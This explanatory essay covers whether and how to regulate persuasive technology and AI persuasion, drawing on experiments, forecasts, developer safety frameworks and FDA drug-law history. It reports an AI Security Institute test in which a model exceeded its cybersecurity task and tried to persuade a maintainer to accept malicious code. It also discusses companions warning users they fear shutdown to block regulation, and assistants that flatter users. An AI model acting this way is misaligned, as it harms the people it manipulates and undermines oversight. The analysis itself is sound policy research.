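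Dickinson concedes that the Californian law gave users meaningful new rights, so the lobbyists did not win everything. Legislators can also exempt small companies or choose rules that cost little to follow. Removing a fake timer, for example, takes far less money and staff than checking every visitor's age. Having no rules can also favour large companies. Schneier and Wanless point out that many of the new tools require large amounts of personal data and computing power, which favours whoever has the most resources.

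### The sceptic's numbers

These arguments change the inputs to the inequality *p* × *e* × *H* > *C*. The history of false alarms is a reason to lower *p*, the probability of serious harm. Abuse by officials, interference with ordinary advocacy and the burden on small companies raise *C*, the cost of the rule.

Suppose the size of the harm, *H*, stays at 100, while its probability, *p*, falls from 0.1 to 0.03 and the cost of the rule, *C*, rises from 5 to 8. A rule that prevents all the harm now has an expected benefit of 3, well below its cost. A rule that prevents 40% of it (*e* = 0.4) has an expected benefit of 1.2.

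The option to repeal the rule could still rescue it. Over ten years the rule costs 0.8 a year. If the government learns the truth after one year, and always repeals the rule when the practice proves harmless, the expected cost is 0.8 + 0.03 × 7.2, or about 1.02. The 40% rule then just passes. But Dickinson argues that outdated statutes are hard to repeal. If *r* is the probability that the government would repeal a needless rule, the expected cost becomes

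0.8 + 7.2 × [0.03 + 0.97 × (1 − *r*)]

and the 40% rule passes only if *r* is above about 0.97. With the original figures for *p* and *C*, the same rule passes if *r* is above about 0.25. Two people could therefore agree on everything about the psychology of persuasion and still disagree about the rule, because one of them has less faith in legislatures. An automatic expiry date would bring *r* close to 1, unless legislators renewed the rule out of habit.

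Evidence could in principle settle *p*, *e* and *r*. Trials can measure what a technique does, and legislative records show how often governments repeal laws that have outlived their purpose. *H* and *C* also depend on values. If a seller influences a woman without her noticing and she is content with her purchase, only a moral judgement can settle whether he has harmed her. Deciding how much weight to give a political parody that nobody published for fear of prosecution also requires a moral judgement. Zarsky describes the view that manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it treats people as mere means. Someone who holds that view could accept a very low *p* and still want a law.

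### Milder remedies

A remedy with a low *C* could pass even on the sceptic's figures. Privacy rules are one candidate, since a company without personal data cannot tailor its appeals. Zarsky doubts they will achieve much, because they usually depend on consent and people routinely agree to terms they have not read. Competition might help if some services attracted users by treating them honestly, but he thinks it does little where one social network or search engine dominates. He offers no measurements for either remedy, and there is better evidence for education and disclosure.

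Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that such systems can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). On a 100-point scale, the reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment, about housing policy, and a marginally significant 3.2 points in the second, which covered fifteen political questions. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

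Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that was promoting a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said they had been talking to a chatbot, so few could have learned this from the label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they were more willing to punish the campaign behind the chatbot. In both sets of experiments, people resisted more when they learned that the chatbot might be trying to persuade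 them.

Shoppers may be harder to protect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which AI systems tried to steer people towards sponsored books. Labels like those in existing online shops did not appear to make the persuasion clear. When participants later learned of the system's intent, the share who stood behind their choice fell by only about five percentage points, and the vast majority still kept the book. This could mean that they were happy with what they had bought, or that the system had changed what they wanted, which is the problem Zarsky raised with the running shoes. The timing of the disclosure may also matter, since the warnings that halved political persuasion came before the conversation.

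If harm falls in proportion to persuasion, a warning that halves persuasion has an expected benefit of 1.5 on the sceptic's figures (0.03 × 0.5 × 100), so it is worth having if its drawbacks add up to less than that. One drawback may be that it also weakens useful persuasion. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning would make a chatbot less effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them. Harris objects to making people protect themselves at all, and compares browser extensions that block addictive feeds to "personal hazmat suits" for people who live beside a nuclear plant.

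Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot, and a campaign that wants to hide its purpose has a strong incentive to write a misleading disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, which would require a new law and an agency to enforce it.

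## The view that future persuasion is the greater danger

Some researchers who study the long-term risks of AI worry that it could become far better at changing minds than any feed or advertisement has been. They think this is a larger problem than the tools people already use, which are the main subject of the debate over new limits. If they are right, legislators also have to ask how today's rules would apply to such systems.

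Some leaders of the AI industry have made similar forecasts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes two of them. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Three years later Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive machines would win over many people, perhaps including himself. The "persuasion apocalypse" that Harris discussed with Wiblin is another such forecast. Harris has long argued that technology overwhelms human weaknesses before it exceeds human strengths, so he sees the danger as continuing a trend that began with social media feeds. Two essays from 2020 and 2021 explain the reasoning behind such forecasts in more detail, and both are more cautious than Harris's phrase.

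### Kokotajlo's gradual decline

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, labelled his argument in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) as speculation. He did not expect AI propaganda to drive the world insane. He thought persuasion tools would probably improve slowly and that defences would improve too. He expected the net result to be some decline in society's ability to work out what is true, "but not a massive one", though he had not ruled out something worse.

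Kokotajlo's list of tools runs from software that analyses which messages work to chatbots and "coaches". A coach studies what is known about the target and tells a human persuader what to say next, without talking to the target itself. He points out that a coach would matter even if it made requests only 30% more likely to succeed. Nobody receiving a request would notice a difference of that size, but a movement that makes a million requests would grow faster than its rivals.

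Kokotajlo expected political and religious movements to use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, which would make beliefs harder to dislodge. A society that finds it harder to settle disagreements would also be slower to notice other dangers, including those from AI. He gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He offered thin evidence, citing the printing press and radio as earlier technologies that may have favoured persuaders, and his own impression that public reasoning had worsened over the previous decade despite search engines and Wikipedia.

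### Barnes's argument about time

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, began by noting that political persuasion usually works poorly. Canvassing in American elections seems to have little or no effect. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda studies she consulted found shifts of perhaps one or two percentage points in vote share.

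Friends and partners probably change people's views much more, though she admits that good data are hard to find. She attributes much of the difference to time. A canvasser has a few minutes with a stranger, while a husband has years with his wife, knows what she cares about, and can return to a subject when she is in the mood for it. Campaigns don't have enough human hours to give every voter this much personal attention, which limits how much anyone can persuade at scale.

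AI removes that limit, because one program can hold a separate conversation with each of several million people for as long as each of them likes. It could persuade people without arguing better than a human does, as long as they spent a lot of time with it. Barnes thought they plausibly would, with AI romantic companions, assistants, tutors and therapists. Trust would then grow over months. Someone whose assistant is always right about train times and tax forms may start to believe what it tells him about a foreign war, which he cannot check. Whoever controls the assistant can choose what it tells him.

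Barnes also thought such systems would be fairly easy to train. For $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats and report their opinions afterwards. The opinions people report right after a chat may not last or affect what they do, but a company whose users come back every day could check again later.

A company might build a persuasive system without meaning to. If it trains an assistant on customers' ratings, the assistant will tend to tell people what they want to hear and harden the beliefs they already have. Because Fogg's definition of persuasive technology requires intent, a law that adopted it could fail to cover this assistant.

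Barnes feared that, in the worst case, movements that spread aggressively would use such systems to keep their members and raise their children in the faith. Society could split into groups that no longer cooperate, or an authoritarian government could make itself very hard to remove.

She also gave a reason to doubt much of this. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate, so evolution should have left few simple ways to take control of a stranger's mind. The CIA looked for such methods in its MKUltra programme and had little success, although Barnes's impression was that the agency did not run the research especially well. The evolutionary argument is strongest for brief encounters with people we have no reason to trust. It is weaker for companions, because humans have always had to learn from the people they live with and could not doubt everything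 they heard.

### Three tests and their probabilities

To make the forecast more precise, Barnes described three possible systems. In the hardest test, a woman is told that she is about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, which may lie to her, try to manipulate her and show her realistic fake videos. She talks to it for as long as she wants. The system counts as "highly competent" if there is about an even chance that she comes away trusting it more than her other sources of information, and still does a few days later.

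The second system is a companion with a personality tailored to one user. It passes if there is an even chance that after some months the user is emotionally attached to it and wants to continue. It must also influence his opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its makers must be able to control which opinions it conveys.

The third is an assistant, which wins trust by being useful. Again, there must be an even chance of success. The user asks it for advice he cannot check, expects it to know better than his friends, lets it filter his news, and can no longer easily switch to another product.

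Barnes estimated the probability that about $100 million of dedicated work, on top of general progress in AI, could produce each system at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave the first system 15%, and the companion and the assistant 30% each. If planning came first, she thought, people should worry mainly about AI systems that seek power, for which manipulation would be one tool among several. She called the figures "very made-up". Adding them together would be a mistake, because the same advances would help with all three.

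She guessed that persuasion, apart from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as the standard scenarios in which alignment fails. But the two overlap, and she also suggested that about a quarter of those scenarios would involve persuasion that affects a whole society. In a note at the top of the essay, she said she had focused too much on which danger would come first. The greater risk might be that developers make AI narrowly obedient while people still cannot protect their own thinking from it.

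### The forecasts in late 2026

Barnes expected fluent conversation and realistic avatars to be well developed within about five years, and she was right about conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, lists passing as human in extended conversations among AI's recent achievements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that, in short text exchanges, AI now changes people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do.

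None of this shows that AI could pass Barnes's hardest test. A person can change her mind about a housing policy without trusting a chatbot above every other source for days. The test also starts with a warning, and in Orchinik and Rand's experiments a much milder warning reduced persuasion by about half.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion more broadly to include building relationships, drawing attention and spreading ideas to a mass audience. By that measure, Linch places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional such as a salesman or diplomat. The superhuman persuasion that Altman predicted has therefore not arrived, since it would require AI to be clearly better than the best humans in several respects. Linch's estimate is moderately uncertain and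 relies more on an overall impression of what AI has done in the world than on experiments.

Experts reached a similar view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They concluded that AI-written content could match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation, though documented, was not widespread. They thought this use might increase as the technology improved.

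Tadepalli explains the gap by noting that volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to listen. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent voters text messages from a chatbot, and only 1.7% of those voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about one in 300 of the voters contacted. Tadepalli takes results like these as evidence that laboratory success does not carry over to politics. They also fit Barnes's argument, since the campaign had to ask strangers for their attention, while people choose to open a companion or an assistant.

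Both kinds of product are common in late 2026, but their effect on users' opinions is much less clear. The persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had only minutes. To test Barnes's companion or assistant properly, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who did not use one.

The year-long gap that Barnes thought would make persuasion a separate problem may also be closing. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test from the summer in which a model was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The model went beyond its instructions and, among other things, tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It used persuasion as one step in a longer task, much as she expected a planning AI to do, though nobody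 had built it to manipulate people.

Kokotajlo's prediction of slow improvement now looks half right. AI improved quickly, going from persuading about as well as ordinary people to out-persuading experts in conversation within a few years, but the visible effects on public life have been as modest as he expected.

### What AI developers promise

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the steps they will take when a model acquires them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. The company dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

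OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks it studies but does not yet track.

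OpenAI's choice makes some sense for election propaganda, because investigators can look for suspicious accounts. It does much less to address an assistant that learns from customer ratings to flatter its users, because no campaign is involved and the flattery may look like good service.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets this level at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches this level to the public, the company must prepare safeguards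 and a written safety case.

The company calls this level exploratory, and its definition gives no figure for how far beliefs must move or how many people must be affected. To help judge how close its models are to this level, Google DeepMind (2026) runs experiments that randomly assign some participants to an AI that steers them and others to material without AI, then compares their attitudes and behaviour. It measures both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. Researchers would have to run such an experiment for months to learn much about AI companions.

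Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model because it thinks the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. If Kokotajlo is right, persuasion tools would weaken the public reasoning that this defence depends on, and slow harm might be harder to notice.

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's list in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is one of four systemic risks named there, alongside cyberattacks, chemical, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over AI. OpenAI describes increasing levels of danger for the other three and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it sets no levels for manipulation. It says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release often suits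 such risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a propaganda campaign in progress, but it gives the company no reason to delay the release of a model that has become too persuasive.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as well. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company acted after one model came close to its critical threshold for hacking and another broke into an outside company's systems. Neither event involved manipulating the public.

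### Are today's rules too weak to matter?

Someone who accepts Barnes's forecast could conclude that current legislation is a distraction. A ban on fake countdown timers would not affect an assistant that has earned its user's trust over six months without telling her a lie she could check. A label saying that she is talking to a machine would not affect it either, because she already knows that. If AI will soon be able to plan over long periods, Barnes's reasoning suggests that the effort should go to alignment instead.

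But a rule can be worth having even if it does nothing about the largest danger. If a ban on hidden subscriptions saves a customer £10 a month, she benefits regardless of what AI can do in 2030. The argument also depends on a sudden jump from weak persuasion now to overwhelming persuasion later. If Kokotajlo is right that the change will come in small steps, today's rules will lose their value gradually, and legislators will have time to extend them. It would still be a mistake to present a law on checkout screens as protection against the systems Barnes describes.

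### Should governments prepare early?

The same forecast can support the opposite conclusion, that governments should start now because institutions take years to build. Regulators need staff who can run experiments and judges who have seen such cases. Researchers need data on how people use companions and assistants today, or they will have no baseline when the products improve.

Waiting could also make it harder to pass any law. In her pessimistic scenario for the 2030s, Barnes imagines companies responding to a threatened regulation by having the companions tell millions of fond users that they fear being modified or shut down. Legislators would then face voters who had heard the industry's case from a companion they trusted.

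How much to spend on preparation depends heavily on guesses. Suppose it costs 2 units and would prevent 5% of a harm of 400 units, provided that persuasive companions arrive early enough to matter and that somebody abuses them. With Barnes's 30% for the first condition and an assumed 50% for the second, the expected benefit is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 400 = 3

and preparation is worth the money. If the first probability is 15%, the benefit falls to 1.5 and it is not. The case is more secure for measures that pay for part of themselves now. If access to platforms' data already brings benefits worth 1 unit, only 1 unit of cost is left to justify, and preparation passes with either figure.

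Early laws can also set bad precedents. If legislators write a law around screens and buttons, courts may learn to look for deceptive buttons and miss the influence of an assistant that gives accurate answers for months and then a slanted one. Experience in measuring influence should be easier to apply to new products than a list of forbidden designs.

A harder problem is that some of the worst persuaders in these forecasts are not companies, so consumer law does not bind them. A regulator cannot fine a foreign intelligence service as it would a business with customers and a bank account in its territory. Since 2024, according to Tadepalli, OpenAI has reported on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. It could find them because they used its product, but a state that runs its own model on its own computers gives OpenAI nothing to investigate. The law can still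 require social networks and app stores to look for such operations, since the messages have to reach the public somewhere, but they will miss some.

Fines would not deter a misaligned AI system either. The law would have to act beforehand by requiring the developer to test whether a model manipulates people to complete its tasks, monitor the model in use, and report incidents like the one at AISI. Such duties belong to AI safety law more than to consumer protection. Legislators would also have to be careful when borrowing categories from developers. Google DeepMind defines its manipulation level in terms of people misusing a model, and treats models that act against their makers' wishes separately. A statute that copied only the manipulation level would not cover the model that tried to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code.

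A new authority could itself become a danger. If officials could read people's conversations with their companions, the government would hold some of the best material in the country for persuading its citizens. That would make Barnes's fear of an authoritarian state that nobody can remove more realistic. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting vetted outside researchers study the data and giving officials only the aggregate results.

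## Whether regulators need to know how an influence works

People who want to limit persuasive technology before anyone fully understands it often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed many drugs for decades before anyone could explain how they worked, and governments controlled those drugs anyway. Evidence that a drug has an effect usually comes from comparing people who took it with similar people who did not. Such a trial can show that a pill lowers fevers even if nobody knows its mechanism of action, the process by which it produces that effect. Similarly, an experiment can show that a countdown timer changes people's behavior even if nobody knows why.

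### How American drug law developed

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, companies did not have to send the government any information before selling a medicine, according to Meadows (2006) in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*. Officials had to prove that a label was false or misleading before they could take the product off the market. The law did require companies to name eleven dangerous ingredients on the label, including opium and alcohol. According to Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, this requirement alone led many manufacturers to stop using dangerous ingredients.

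In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered false statements about what a medicine contained, but not about what it cured. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims about cures if the seller intended to defraud his customers. Officials then had to prove what the seller believed. In the 1930s they took the maker of Banbar to court. Banbar was a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and horsetail, and some diabetics were taking it instead of insulin. The maker produced letters from grateful customers to show that he had acted in good faith. Officials lost the case even though they matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes.

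The officials in the Banbar case had good evidence of what happened to the patients, but they lost because the law depended on the seller's state of mind. A law that adopted Klenk's definition of manipulation, which depends on why a company chose its method, could fail the same way unless investigators had access to the company's internal records.

In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It had not tested the mixture on animals or people, and 107 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law did not prescribe any particular kind of test, and a company could start selling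 if the FDA had not responded after 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

Much of the evidence companies sent in was poor. Junod quotes William Goodrich, a former chief counsel of the FDA, who recalled companies handing out samples to doctors and getting back letters such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

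Thalidomide brought the next change. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, describes the case in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. In 1960 a new FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application to sell the drug, already a popular sleeping pill in Europe. She refused because the company had not adequately shown it was safe. She knew of neurological side effects in long-term users, but reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe only in 1961. Because the 1938 law made the company supply evidence of safety, it protected most Americans from a danger Kelsey did not know about. But the company had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors, and Junod reports that more than a dozen affected babies are thought to have been born in the United States.

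In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, Congress required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts that a drug has the effect its maker claims. A company needed the FDA's positive approval, had to keep records and report on experience with the drug, and could lose the approval if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe. The law's six grounds for refusing an application cover safety, effectiveness, manufacturing and labelling, and do not include ignorance of how the drug works.

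Congress also made the FDA re-examine the drugs it had accepted since 1938 on the basis of safety alone. Thirty panels of experts reviewed them. Manufacturers filed dozens of requests for hearings to save drugs that the agency wanted to withdraw. By the end of 1971, the agency had not found enough evidence in any of the requests to justify a hearing.

This history supports the claims that regulators can control persuasive technology using outcome trials and reports of harm, and that early laws can require less than later ones. Later drug laws required more partly because testing methods had improved. Austin Bradford Hill's streptomycin trial, which helped establish random assignment in medicine, appeared in 1948, ten years after Congress first required safety tests. Regulators of websites would start with better methods, because companies already assign visitors at random to different versions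 of a page. Congress acted in 1938 and 1962 only after disasters, so the history does not show that weak laws grow stronger on their own.

### Drugs that nobody could explain

People used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. According to the medical review *Aspirin*, the tablets went on sale in 1900, and John Vane showed in 1971 that the drug suppresses the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. But aspirin reached the market before any federal drug law existed, so its early history shows only that governments tolerated a drug nobody understood.

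Lithium is a better example because the FDA approved it under the stricter rules of 1962. The psychiatrist John Cade gave it to ten patients with mania in Australia in 1949, and some recovered enough to leave hospital. *Lithium orotate* recounts that in the same year, table salt substitutes made from lithium chloride were poisoning Americans. The FDA banned the substitutes after several deaths. Medical interest in lithium grew in North America in the 1960s, once doctors had an instrument that could accurately track its level in the blood.

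The FDA approved lithium in 1970. The prescribing information in *Lithium Carbonate* warns that the drug can be toxic at doses close to those that work, so doctors should not start treatment unless they can measure blood levels promptly. The label reproduced in NDCList's *FDA Label for Lithium Carbonate* states that the drug's specific biochemical mechanism in mania "is unknown". Doctors made lithium safer by measuring how much of it each patient had absorbed, which they could do without knowing how it treated mania.

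Drugs approved without a clear mechanism are now a minority, but they are not rare. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found that the mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023 (about 8%) and for 12 of the 424 approved in Europe (about 3%). Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, examined the 27 treatments made of living human cells that the FDA had approved. The official documents for at least four of them state that the mechanism is unknown or not established.

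### From drugs to algorithms

Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, applied this reasoning to software that even its makers cannot explain. In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, Scherer (2017) points out that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, when the leading theory was that bad smells caused infectious diseases. Doctors also prescribe many psychiatric drugs whose workings are barely understood. Scherer argues that society accepts this because companies must test drugs thoroughly before selling them, and the tests will very probably reveal hidden dangers.

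He concluded that companies should test opaque AI systems rigorously too, but he did not want an equivalent of the FDA for AI. He thought the FDA's model would be neither practical nor effective for such a complex technology, and he expected courts to demand better testing instead. He also warned that long, expensive tests would favour the largest companies, as they have in the drug industry.

Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Olaf Groth went further in Wired's *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). They were concerned with feeds that learn from each click what to show next. In their view, the designers wrongly assumed that people's tastes are fixed, when the software changes those tastes and makes users more predictable and more extreme. Engineers test only whether the code runs properly, which Nitzberg and Groth compared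 to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredients.

One proposal was an oversight body staffed by psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. It would review large or risky systems more closely, much as the FDA examines medicines more strictly than food supplements. A new algorithm would first run in a simulated society, then reach a small group of users before it is released to the whole market.

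The essay offers no trial evidence that feeds made people more extreme. The first stage of the plan, simulating a society, also requires a model of how people react to what they see and then influence each other. Drug-style trials are supposed to make that knowledge of mechanism unnecessary. If the model is wrong, a harmful feed could pass the simulation. The second stage, which tries the algorithm on a small group of real users, is closer to what drug regulators do.

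### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of customers on an ordinary checkout page make a harmful choice, such as buying insurance they already have. A regulator wants to know whether a new design raises this to 12%. She assigns customers at random to the old page or the new one. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of two percentage points, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people she needs in each group is

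*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the results vary randomly. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects take many people to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take about 14,700 people per group.

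A university might struggle to recruit 7,600 shoppers for the first trial, but a large online shop could do it in a day. But the shop might prefer a smaller trial. With 200 people in each group, the chance of detecting the rise to 12% is about one in ten. If the law allowed any design that had not been shown to cause significant harm, a company could benefit from running trials too small to detect harm. A better rule would require the company to show that any rise is probably below an agreed limit.

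Detecting rare harms takes larger trials. If a companion chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis that put them in hospital, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. A trial with 3,800 people using the chatbot would have only about a one in three chance of including at least one case. If 100 million people later used it, about 10,000 would end up in hospital.

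A single crisis also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some people would have had one anyway. If one in 10,000 people would have a crisis without the chatbot and using it doubles that rate, a regulator needs about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, which is why they keep collecting reports after a medicine goes on sale. These reports work best for unusual injuries, like the missing limbs of babies exposed to thalidomide. They are much less informative about overspending or poor sleep, which have many other causes.

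### Carpenter's warnings

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA at length, is wary of people who invoke the agency in other debates. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that the debate has relied on "vague metaphors". They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A law that requires only testing, or only a licence, does not meet this definition.

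The two parts strengthen each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would, so the company runs more tests. A drug company also needs approval for its next product, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. That incentive could help with the secrecy that Harris complains about, but it would be weaker for a platform that earns most of its money from a feed already in use.

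Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because of conditions that people take for granted. A drug is a definite molecule, and everyone knows which company is responsible for it. Regulators know where to look for most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can measure them. They can see when a company runs a trial, and it is hard to sell a new medicine in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions, because outsiders can modify a model after its release and many of the possible harms have never happened.

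A large social network does better on some of these points, since it has a known owner and cannot hide from its users. It does worse on showing regulators its tests. If each trial had a 20% chance of missing a harm, a company that secretly ran five would have a two in three chance that at least one missed it, and it could submit that one. A regulator would therefore have to make companies register trials before starting them.

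Even in medicine, companies do not always finish the tests they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. If regulators approved persuasive products quickly and left the studies for afterwards, they would need to penalize companies that never did them.

In an earlier working paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) describes how hard it is to decide which products to cover. If the definition is too broad, inspectors have too many products to examine and will miss some dangers, but if it is too narrow, dangerous products escape review. He adds that it took a century or more to learn what commonly goes wrong with drugs and how often. He does not think approval of AI is impossible, and suggests that governments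 could try out parts of the system without committing to a whole new FDA.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An effective drug usually helps the person who takes it, whereas an effective checkout page helps the seller, sometimes at the customer's expense. If a government copied the 1962 drug law and made companies prove that their persuasive designs work, it would reject weak designs and approve powerful ones. The 1938 safety test is easier to apply to persuasive technology. Proof of effectiveness makes sense only where a company promises the user a benefit, as when the maker of a meditation app says that it reduces stress.

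A pill contains the same dose next year, but a platform may change its feed every day and show each user something different. If a regulator tested 365 harmless versions a year, and each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding harm, about nine of them would appear harmful. She could instead test the whole system that chooses what people see. The platform could keep a small random group of users on an older feed for a year and compare them with everyone else. This would measure the combined effect of all the changes, but it would not identify which change was responsible, and it would find harm only after it had happened.

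Drug law also lets the maker of a generic version avoid repeating the original trials. Meadows explains that the maker must show that the same amount of the active ingredient reaches the bloodstream over the same length of time. This shortcut depends on knowing that equal amounts in the blood will have equal effects. But two feeds that each keep people watching for an hour a day could have different effects, because one might show cookery and the other material about extreme dieting.

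**The harm may fall on society.** A drug trial compares individuals, but a feed could damage public debate even if no single user were noticeably worse off. People in the comparison group would also talk to friends who used the feed, so the two groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the feed's effect. Researchers can reduce this bias by assigning whole towns at random, but people in the same town tend to be alike, so each extra person adds less information. With 1,000 users per town and a modest correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the earlier trial would need about 42,000 people in each group instead of 3,800, or about 42 towns per group. Such a trial is feasible for a feature that changes local behaviour, but not for a national election, because no other country holds the same election without the feed.

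**There is no accepted test for autonomy, or whether a decision was really someone's own.** Medical trials, by contrast, measure how patients feel, function or survive, and doctors have reliable tests for liver damage. A regulator could still count unwanted subscriptions, lost sleep, or hours online that users say they regret. These measures would detect many of the practices that worry consumer agencies. But even a larger trial would miss hidden influence that leaves people content, as in Susser and colleagues' example of the friends and the martinis.

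An easily measured substitute for harm or benefit can also mislead. Since 1992, FDA rules have allowed the agency to approve some drugs because, for example, they shrink tumours, on condition that the company later verifies that patients benefit. A regulator might similarly restrict a feed because it increases the time people spend on it, but would then have to check whether the extra time did them any harm.

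Unlike drugs, persuasive messages are speech. A government that must approve every message before publication can silence its critics, and courts treat such systems with great suspicion. The danger is smaller if the regulator looks only at features such as autoplay or hidden cancellation buttons, which work the same way whatever the message. Reporting harm after release also doesn't require anyone to ask permission to speak. A chatbot that argues about politics is much harder to regulate this way, because the regulator would have to review what it says.

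Requiring advance approval can also slow the development of new products. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames this partly on regulators' fear of taking risks, though another cause is probably that the easiest discoveries tend to come first. A checkout page that waited years for approval would be out of date before anyone used it, and few of the harms it could do are serious enough to justify the delay. Advance approval may make sense only for products such as AI companions for children, where the possible harm is greater and a company can afford to run a trial.

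### When the mechanism matters

A trial shows what happened to the people who took part, but predicting what will happen to different people requires some idea of why it happened. Simon and colleagues give the example of Herceptin, a breast cancer drug that targets a protein called HER2. Because doctors know this, they can test patients for HER2 and give the drug to those it is likely to help.

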